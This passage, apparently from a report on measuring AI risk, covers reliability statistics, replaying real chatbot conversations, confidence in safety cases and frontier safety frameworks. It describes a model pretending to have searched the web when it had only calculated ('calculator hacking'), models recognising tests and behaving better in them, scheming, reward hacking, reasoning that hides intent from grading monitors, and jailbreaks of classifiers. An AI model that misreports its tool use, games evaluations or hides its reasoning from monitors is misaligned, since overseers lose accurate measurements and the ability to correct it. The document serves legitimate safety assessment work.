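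Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the limit in a way that is easy to remember. Suppose that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that an observer began with no particular beliefs about its failure rate. The observer's probability that it will run for a further time t without failing should then be

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

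If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first, or starting with good reasons to believe that the system is reliable.

Those reasons might come from the developer's earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini show that these don't help much either. If n products made by the same method have all been reliable enough, and the observer again began with no particular beliefs, the probability that the next product will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model promoted for doing things its predecessors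 could not.

A developer of AI models can test much faster than the makers of flight software, because it can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once and ask each a new question every few seconds. Butler and Finelli recognised that fast testing could help in some cases. They calculated that a system that acts only once a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test, could be tested to their one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written 20 years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that other doubts matter more when testing is fast. These include whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted, and running more tests doesn't reduce either doubt.

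They also reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below some fixed limit. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that its developer can collect. A developer could demonstrate a very low rate of forbidden answers if it could generate realistic questions and mark the answers reliably, but it cannot simulate a biological attack a million times to count the deaths.

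### A year without a catastrophe

Suppose the developer releases its chatbot, and a year passes without a biological attack. By the same arithmetic that gives 275 million miles, that year shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly probability of an attack is below 95%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without an attack. Supporting the outcome claim in the running example, an added probability of less than one in ten million, would take 30 million years.

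A year without harm does little to show which of two low risk estimates is right. Suppose a board member thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in ten million. The chance of a year without harm is 99.9% at the higher risk and 99.99999% at the lower. After such a year, the board member should put the probability of the lower risk at 50.03%, up from 50%.

Car companies make up for the shortage of time by running many cars at once, as in Butler and Finelli's example of 10,000 copies. This does not work for catastrophes, because all of a chatbot's users live in the same world. A million users for a year provide a lot of evidence about what the chatbot tells people, but only one year of evidence about whether anybody commits a mass attack. A developer could combine its record with those of other companies, but that would give a few dozen years at most. There is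 also no world without the chatbot to compare with.

A year without an attack is still evidence against claims that the risk is very high. If the chance of an attack were 50% each year, the chance of five years without one would be about 3%. But boards and regulators are mostly choosing between small probabilities and even smaller ones, and a few years without an attack do little to distinguish between those.

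Littlewood and Strigini set out the choices for a system whose required reliability nobody can demonstrate. Its owners can decide not to use it, use it while admitting that they have limited confidence in its safety, or set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. Setting a less demanding requirement makes the decision a political one about how much risk is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini think the owners should not stretch the technical evidence until it appears to meet the original requirement.

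### Harms that leave a record

Most harms from chatbots are more common than catastrophes, and developers can see some of them. If a chatbot produces sexual content that its rules forbid, or lies about having used a tool, the evidence is in the conversation. The developer can estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of conversations.

OpenAI has published some statistics of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. One behaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a service that sends 10 million replies a day would produce about 3,500 cases daily,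 so the developer could measure the behaviour quickly.

This rate measures misbehaviour, not harm. A user might get the right answer and be misled only about where it came from. To support a claim about harm, OpenAI would also need to know what people did with the answers.

Developers often cannot see harm that happens outside the conversation. If someone follows bad medical advice and falls ill, the conversation may look like thousands of others in which the user ignored the advice or had a different condition. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote it, or which one. Such harms could be frequent and still go uncounted. Measuring them would take surveys, medical records or police reports, and a way to link the harms to a particular model.

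Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed within the conversations themselves. OpenAI calculates its rates by having another language model label each reply, and to detect deceptive behaviour, that model often relies on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions. The measured rate could then fall even if the behaviour stayed as common.

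The sample also has gaps. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, OpenAI staff and everyone who does not let the company use their data to improve its models. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat. A rate measured on the remaining traffic may be accurate for ordinary users but wrong for the few who matter most to the outcome claim.

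Even common behaviour in ordinary chats has no single true rate. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions after release. A figure from one month may therefore be out of date by the next, even if the model has not changed.

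### Extrapolating from near failures

A developer would rather know about failures before release, but a test may contain 1,000 prompts while a popular service answers billions. If none of the 1,000 produces a dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of dangerous answers, which would still allow millions of them in deployment.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the dangerous behaviour on any one try. This gives more information than recording only whether the prompt worked, because a chatbot's answers vary and a prompt that fails once might succeed on the hundredth try. They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

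In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance. Using ten times as many prompts has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will get a dangerous answer one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will get one one time in ten. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

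Formally, if p is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −log(−log p).

Jones and colleagues take the ten prompts with the highest scores and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives some reason to expect the points for the highest scores to lie close to a straight line. They extend this line to make a forecast for larger numbers of prompts.

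Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers cannot test software the way they test a bridge, by measuring how it bends under increasing loads, because a program can work perfectly on one input and fail completely on the next. Elicitation probabilities partly answer this old objection. They provide a measurement somewhat like bending, because they show that some prompts are much closer to causing a failure than others, even when none has yet caused one.

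To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with results from up to 90,000 others. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence, which is quick to calculate. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

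Some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off, because the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten. Erring high is safer, because a forecast that is too high creates some unnecessary work for the developer, while one that is too low might lead it to release a dangerous model.

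In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers treated a keyword anywhere in the chatbot's answer as a sign that the answer contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 prompts to a billion. The forecast prompts also have to come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing what fails. In the running example, the method could improve the developer's estimate of how often its chatbot will give a dangerous answer to a known style of request.

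### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also make tests resemble deployment by building them from real conversations. OpenAI had already been doing this with a set of "challenging prompts", taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These are good for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes. But because OpenAI chose them for being difficult, they can't be used to measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

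Williams and colleagues instead take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off just after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast, which OpenAI can compare with the rates in real conversations once the new model is released.

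In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. They also tested the method on earlier models whose rates were already known. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

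The replays were most useful when a model's behaviour had changed. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance. However, many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of the previous model. Assuming no change gave a better forecast than the replays for nine of the 20 behaviours, and on the researchers' main measure the replays were no better overall than that assumption.

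The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies in the replays and 35.2 in real use, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the system that ran the replays and the one that serves real users. When they removed the effect of those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method, but a developer does not know before release which forecasts will be wrong by a factor of 21.

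Outsiders cannot normally see a company's private conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need to test models under realistic conditions. The OpenAI team therefore replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still low enough for an outsider to notice if a company's published rate were wrong by a factor of ten.

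Replays cannot reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model fails catastrophically in one conversation in 10 million, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to how a new model will behave when it can do much more than the old one, because people will start to ask it for different things.

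### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in deployment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which would make its results too reassuring. This would affect any claim that relies on refusal training or on trusting the model, but it is less of a worry for a separate classifier that only labels text.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by showing a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asking it to classify each one. They also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any thinking about how people were overseeing or marking its work, which they call metagaming. Two of the groups of tests looked for scheming (secretly working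 against the developer's intentions) and reward hacking (cheating to get a task marked as complete).

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

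The model also recognised at least 98.9% of each group of ordinary ability tests, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. It often relied on obvious clues, like exam-style wording or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or seeking help with homework.

A large test could be almost uninformative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, which would normally give an upper bound of 0.1% on its rate of misbehaviour. If it recognised 99% of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only 30 results are informative, and the upper bound is about 10%. Running another 3,000 tests of the same kind would reduce it only to about 5%.

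That is the worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may behave no differently if it does. GPT-5.2 could identify every reward-hacking test when asked, but mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. But Williams and colleagues found that when such thoughts did occur, they appeared to affect the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the replays. Written reasoning may also omit some of what influences an answer, so a low rate of mentions is only weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

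Replaying real conversations largely removes the clues, as the table shows. This is harder for agents, which act through tools such as code editors and web services, because a developer cannot safely run an unreleased model on real systems to see whether it causes damage. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When this imitator had only basic information, a model asked to pick out the real record from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitator access to the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

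These corrections work best for everyday behaviour, because company logs contain many requests for homework help and very few situations in which a model could help kill thousands of people. Tests of such situations usually have to be invented, and invented tests are the ones that GPT-5.2 most easily recognised as tests.

As a next step, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying mainly the riskiest conversations in a developer's logs and then correcting for that selection. If 1% of conversations accounted for all the catastrophic failures, a million replays drawn from that 1% would include about ten cases of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations overall. But the developer would first have to know which 1% to choose. And if a failure depends on an ability that only the new model has, the old logs may not contain any conversation that would bring it out.

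## How much confidence is left by the top of the argument?

By now the developer has classifier tests, a red-team result, expert estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, and forecasts from replayed conversations. Some doubt remains about each. The outcome claim depends on all of them, so the board needs to know how large the combined doubt is.

### Probability and confidence

The outcome claim is that the chatbot adds less than one in ten million to the yearly chance of a mass attack. One board member might be 60% confident that this claim is true and another 95%. Bad news about the red team's skills should lower their confidence, but it doesn't change the one in ten million in the claim.

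Confidence in this sense is also broader than the "95% confidence" in the rule of three, because it has to account for unrepresentative test items and wrong labels.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. Much of this uncertainty comes from gaps in their knowledge, so they will probably always need expert judgment. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that a proper assessment of risk needs a number for confidence in the claim as well as one for the risk.

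### Why a little doubt matters so much

Suppose an engineer claims that a reactor's shutdown system fails at most once in every 10,000 times that operators need it, and is 95% confident of this. To work out the chance that it fails next time, Bloomfield (2024) uses the formula

expected failure probability = c × p + (1 − c) × w,

where c is the confidence, p is the claimed limit and w is the highest the failure probability could be if the claim is wrong. If the engineer knows nothing about w, it could be 1, meaning that the system always fails. The worst case is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%. This is 500 times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. If the engineer claimed one failure in a million with the same confidence, the worst case would still be 5%.

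A developer can often rule out the worst case. Suppose the board accepts that the chatbot adds at most one in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an attack, even if the safety case is wrong. With 95% confidence in the outcome claim, the expected added risk could still be about one in 20,000, again 500 times the claim's limit. The board would need 99.99% confidence to bring it down to twice the limit.

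Even so, 95% confidence can be very useful if an engineer has it before testing starts. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no particular beliefs about a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a one in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that aircraft makers can be more confident because the way they designed and checked the software gives them good reason to expect few or no critical faults. If they are 95% sure there are none, then after the same 1,000 hours the chance of another 10,000 without a failure is at least 96%, however bad the software might be if it does have faults. They can also start with a few aircraft and rely increasingly on the operating record as it grows.

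The same argument would be hard to make for a chatbot's safeguards. Testers found at least one high-risk technique against each of the four classifier designs that Cunningham and colleagues studied, so a developer has little reason to start out 95% sure that a new design has no serious weakness.

### Carrying confidence up the tree

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. Assessors first check that the claims on each level together imply the claim above them. They then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference. The affected claim and every claim above it remain unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater or shows that the remaining doubt is negligible. The assessors put numbers on their confidence only after completing these steps.

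The method originally had two rules for carrying those numbers upward. Under the product rule, confidence in a claim is the product of the confidence in its parts:

c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

Under the sum of doubts, the assessor adds up the doubts about the parts, where doubt is one minus confidence, and subtracts the total from one:

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

With 90% confidence in each of three parts, the product rule gives 73% and the sum of doubts gives 70%. Both rules assume that the argument needs every part. The product rule also assumes that the doubts are independent, while the sum of doubts gives the lowest possible confidence however the doubts are related.

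In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. The fragment's top claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. The fragment has seven parts: the evidence for each step, a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and a further side-claim that no time is lost between the steps.

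For 95% confidence at the top of the argument, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the claims, and a complete safety case would have many more parts. The table extends their calculation.

| Parts | Confidence at the top if each part has 99.3%, product rule | The same, sum of doubts | Confidence each part needs for 95% at the top, product rule |
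|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 87% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 70% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% | 99.95% |

These figures can be too pessimistic. The product is the probability that every part is true, but the claim at the top may be true even if one part is false. If the developer takes two days to detect an attack but only four to update the safety case, it still meets the seven-day limit.

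The rules also assign lower confidence to more thorough arguments. When a developer writes down an assumption it had left unstated, the argument gains a part and its calculated confidence falls. Deleting the assumption would raise the figure again without making the system any safer.

In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they instead choose a rule for each step according to how its parts are related. They illustrate this with three parts that have 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

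| How the parts support the claim | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim needs all three, and their doubts may be related in any way | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| The claim needs all three, and their doubts are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each part builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional confidences | 76% |
| Each part covers a different third of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
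| Each part is an independent argument for the whole claim | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

(The third row uses 89% for the second part if the first is true, and 95% for the third if the first two are true.)

Two reviewers could therefore agree about every piece of evidence, yet one could get 55% and the other 99.7%. A developer that reports a confidence figure has to defend both its inputs and the rule it used to combine them. For the seven-day fragment, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the confidence in the three steps is exactly right, because each step is defined as following the one before.

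Averaging is the rule most likely to mislead a developer whose system has adversaries. It works for a claim about a problem that arises by chance, if each possible problem is weighted by its likelihood. But an attacker who can choose between three routes will look for the one with the weakest defences. If the developer is only 80% confident about that route, the average of 85% across all three is too high.

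### Several lines of argument

The last row of the table suggests that separate lines of support can keep confidence from falling as the argument grows. Engineers call an argument with several such lines "multi-legged". *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Littlewood and Bloomfield, 2004) presented the idea to nuclear engineers. If two independent lines each give 90% confidence in the same claim, the claim loses its support only if both fail. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so together the lines give 99% confidence.

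The developer in the running example might try this for its outcome claim. One line of argument could be that novices cannot get past the safeguards, and another that novices would fail in the laboratory even with the chatbot's full help. The second line would still hold if someone found a universal jailbreak. But both lines assume that the people attempting an attack are novices. If the developer is 95% confident of this, its confidence in the outcome claim is 0.99 × 0.95, or 94%. Adding more lines that depend on the same assumption could not raise it above 95%.

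Bloomfield and Rushby give a stranger example, in which testing gives 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together, the two lines of evidence give 99.5%. But the assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the lines are different enough and independent, and multiplying by this lowers the result to 89.5%, so adding the second line has apparently made the case weaker than testing alone. This seems too harsh if the side-claim concerns only independence, because the testing would be just as good if the code analysis added nothing. Multiplying makes sense for an assumption that both lines need, such as the one about novices.

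Doubts about separate lines can also be correlated, just as the misses of separate classifiers can, and the second line then adds less.

A second piece of evidence supports a claim most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its system is safe, and a safe system would always pass the next test. A pass raises that confidence to only 82% if an unsafe system would also pass 90% of the time, but to 98% if an unsafe system would pass 10% of the time. A second set of prompts from the same generator is probably closer to the 90% case, and a laboratory trial might be closer to the 10% case.

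### Strong claims held weakly

Developers can also gain confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of damage above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage. The first claim is stronger, but the argument for it would probably deserve less confidence.

A weaker claim can give a better worst case if it is held with more confidence. In Bloomfield's formula, the worst case is roughly the claimed limit plus the doubt. For the shutdown system, a limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence gave about 5%. A limit of one in 1,000 with 99.9% confidence gives 0.2%, which is 25 times lower, although the claim is ten times weaker. When the doubt is much larger than the limit, proving a stricter limit barely lowers the worst case.

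Weakening a claim raises confidence because it leaves room for errors below it in the tree. Suppose the developer's original risk limit requires that fewer than 20 people a year attempt an attack. If the developer allows 100 times as much risk and nothing else changes, that number rises to 2,000. An expert who is unsure whether fewer than 20 people will try might be almost certain that fewer than 2,000 will.

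A developer doesn't have to choose only one limit. It could word its outcome claim like this, again with invented numbers:

> We are 95% confident that a year of deployment adds less than one in ten million to the probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. We are 99.9% confident that it adds less than one in 100,000. If both statements are wrong, we believe it adds no more than one in 1,000.

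If the board accepts all three statements, the expected added risk is at most about one in 600,000. If it accepts only the first and third, the risk could be as high as one in 20,000. The middle statement lowers the worst case about thirtyfold, while tightening the first limit to one in a billion would hardly affect it. The board can also learn from this wording how bad things could be if the main argument fails, which it couldn't learn from the claim that deployment "poses no unacceptable risk".

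Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recommend that developers who want to argue for a particular probability state it in their claims and justify it there, rather than derive it afterwards from a general rule for confidence.

### Where the numbers come from

All of this arithmetic depends on somebody deciding whether a claim deserves 90% confidence or 80%. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence and found examples where nine of them gave implausible results. For two of the other three, the published papers had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and vary. They concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

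In one of their examples, a method averages the confidence in each part. If two parts have 95% and 50% confidence, the average is 72.5%. But if the developer splits the stronger part into ten, each with 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, and the weak part has little effect on it. With another method, cutting confidence that a hazard list is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence that the system is safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

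Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods' results were accurate. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same argument twice, their ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. The method's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much.

Many practitioners are sceptical of numerical confidence too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and one viewed it positively.

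Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the bad examples because assessors check the logic first. Assessors would not accept a hazard list with 0.01% confidence, so they would stop before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the splitting example contrived, since each tenth of a set of tests would deserve less confidence than the whole. These are fair answers to the examples, but Bloomfield and Rushby support their new rules with derivations and worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or studies of past cases.

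Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the tree. This would let outsiders reproduce the estimates, but the estimates could still be wrong. In Murray and colleagues' work, the simulated experts' estimates sometimes differed widely from those of human experts.

Leaving out the numbers is also risky. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Companies' risk reports often state their verdicts in words too. But Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the *Challenger* disaster, where managers trusted a numerical risk estimate over their engineers' worries about rubber seals in cold weather.

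### Doubts about the whole argument

Anyone who puts a figure on confidence also assumes that the argument is of the right kind. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its makers have dealt with them. They developed Assurance 2.0 mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, and nobody understands a large language model that well.

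Feakins and colleagues add that developers who leave out other industries' practices can't cite those industries' record to justify AI safety cases. For example, Feakins and colleagues find evidence in the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues that is attached directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument for why the evidence supports it. Barrett and colleagues expanded this claim into their seven-part fragment. Spelling out the missing steps made the claim much easier to criticise and showed how much confidence each step would need.

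Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views Feakins and colleagues discuss, doubts that anyone could make a strong enough case against scheming in time. He asks for a safety case showing that AI systems that outperform top human experts pose less than about a 0.25% risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the lifetime of the company. If everything researchers can learn from a system's design, its behaviour and experiments on other models looks favourable, he thinks his probability that the system is scheming might fall to about 3%. He gives only about a 15% chance that the evidence will turn out so well.

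Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take a twelvefold reduction. A developer might try to justify that reduction with a control argument, which claims that its safeguards would stop the system even if it were scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction, which would leave 0.3%, is infeasible. He thinks companies have less than a 20% chance of producing such a safety case if they build these systems within four years.

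These are one researcher's judgments, and Greenblatt acknowledges that estimates of scheming depend heavily on people's prior beliefs. If the evidence favours safety by ten to one, someone who starts with a 30% probability of scheming should end at about 4%, and someone who starts at 3% should end at about 0.3%. Only the second is close to the target. A developer could therefore persuade one reviewer but not the other with the same safety case.

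Greenblatt finds a safety case for a 5% limit more feasible, though still difficult. A developer could be more confident in this weaker claim, but many people would consider a 5% risk of extinction unacceptable. His estimates also concern scheming by extremely capable systems, so a developer might still be able to make a good case about novices and a chatbot's classifiers.

He also worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. Feakins and colleagues respond that people in established industries use safety cases to gather evidence about risks throughout development. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and propose appointing challengers, inside and outside the company, to find defeaters. They compare this to a trial, where the prosecution makes up for the bias of the defence. They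 also cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it might launch by accident.

### Finding the weakest part

Calculating confidence can be useful even to somebody who doesn't believe the result, because it can show which part of the argument to improve. Barrett and colleagues first tried their seven-part fragment with invented figures, including 60% for the evidence that monitoring would detect every new attack within a day. The product rule gave 20% at the top, and the sum of doubts gave zero. Neither result shows how safe a real system is, but under the product rule, raising the 60% to 90% would increase the result by half, while raising another part from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth. These proportions don't depend on the other six figures, so the developer should probably work on its monitoring first.

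Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters, or doubts about the argument, by how likely they are to be right, how much they would affect the top-level claim and how much work it would take to investigate them. An easy check that could invalidate the whole argument should come before a laborious one that would change little.

Bloomfield and Rushby found a less obvious weak point in a software testing example, using probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air". In their model, a faulty program would pass its tests about 33% of the time, largely because the procedure for judging whether each output was correct was unreliable. Requiring a check that the specification was clear enough to test against reduced this to 13%. Running more tests with the same procedure would not have fixed that weakness. The chatbot's developer relies on a similar procedure, a grader that scores the answers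 its red team obtains. If the grader marks usable answers as useless, faulty safeguards could pass.

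## What level of claim do frontier safety frameworks and laws ask for?

Before a board releases a chatbot, it has to know which claim the release requires, as well as how confident to be in each claim. Most leading AI companies have addressed this in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards and how the company decides. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that they also set conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards are insufficient. A framework usually defines sufficient safeguards in a sentence or two, and that wording determines what the company has to prove.

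### Fewer than 1 in 20

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, set unusually specific conditions in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. To guard against misuse, it required a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. To guard against loss of control, it required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe.

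These are component claims. The company can leave its filters on during the test, but the test still measures responses to a fixed set of items, not what a persistent person could get from the live service. Suppose the chatbot in the running example answers just under 5% of restricted queries, and each try is independent. A novice who repeats each question until the chatbot answers it needs about 20 tries per answer, so six usable answers take about 120 requests, or two a day for two months. The chatbot would pass xAI's test, but the developer's system claim would be false, because it allows answers to no more than five of the 50 questions.

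A system can also pass by luck. If its true answer rate is 6%, it will answer fewer than ten of 200 test queries, and so pass, about 23% of the time. If a developer tests three versions with that same rate, there is a 55% chance that at least one passes. The developer could show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% only if the system answered no more than four of the 200 queries.

The 50% limit on lying is also odd because a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The wildfire satellite's 95% target came from the hazard of a missed fire, but it is hard to think of a hazard that would make 50% the right limit for lying.

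Companies can also set pass marks for broader claims. In the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, Amazon's pass mark for material uplift applied to what people could do with the model, which is closer to harm than the share of queries the model answers.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to developing an "affirmative case" for models that might pursue goals of their own. The case had to identify the most immediate risks of this kind and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, quotes this commitment from the version then in force. Saying that risks are acceptable is an outcome claim, and Anthropic had to support it whatever its competitors did.

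The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what the company will do on its own. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach certain capabilities give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. The company will "strive to advance" such recommendations, but it does not commit to following them alone or unconditionally.

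Anthropic's unilateral commitments are narrower. When its models reach the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it will keep a minimum set of protections, including classifiers, access controls and security measures. When they reach the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, where a model could secretly do serious damage in an important setting, it will describe the models' capabilities and how it monitors them.

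So for the same sabotage capability, the industry needs to make an outcome claim and Anthropic needs to provide a description. That description could be complete and accurate even if the risk were high. The commitment on weapons is easier to enforce, because an auditor can check whether the classifiers exist. But a classifier that misses half of all harmful requests would pass that check, so the commitment also needs a claim about how well the classifiers work.

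A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world may be no safer, and the company loses its influence over them. But this argument is about whether Anthropic should continue despite the risk, and it doesn't lower the risk. A reader could easily mistake a decision to continue for a finding that continuing is safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, puts the industry recommendations in a separate chapter, as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) did. Anthropic's decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying particular models, given the risks, appear in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. The reports go to the company's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Outside reviewers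 also examine them.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy now depends on trust, because its central standard is flexible and Anthropic can change the policy at any time. That fairly describes the "strong argument" standard, since the phrase sets no minimum strength. It is less fair to the company's roadmap, a separate list of dated safety goals, some of which outsiders could in principle check.

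One of those goals was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. This is good evidence that Anthropic's tests have improved, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on how many jailbreaks remain.

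### "Sufficiently minimized"

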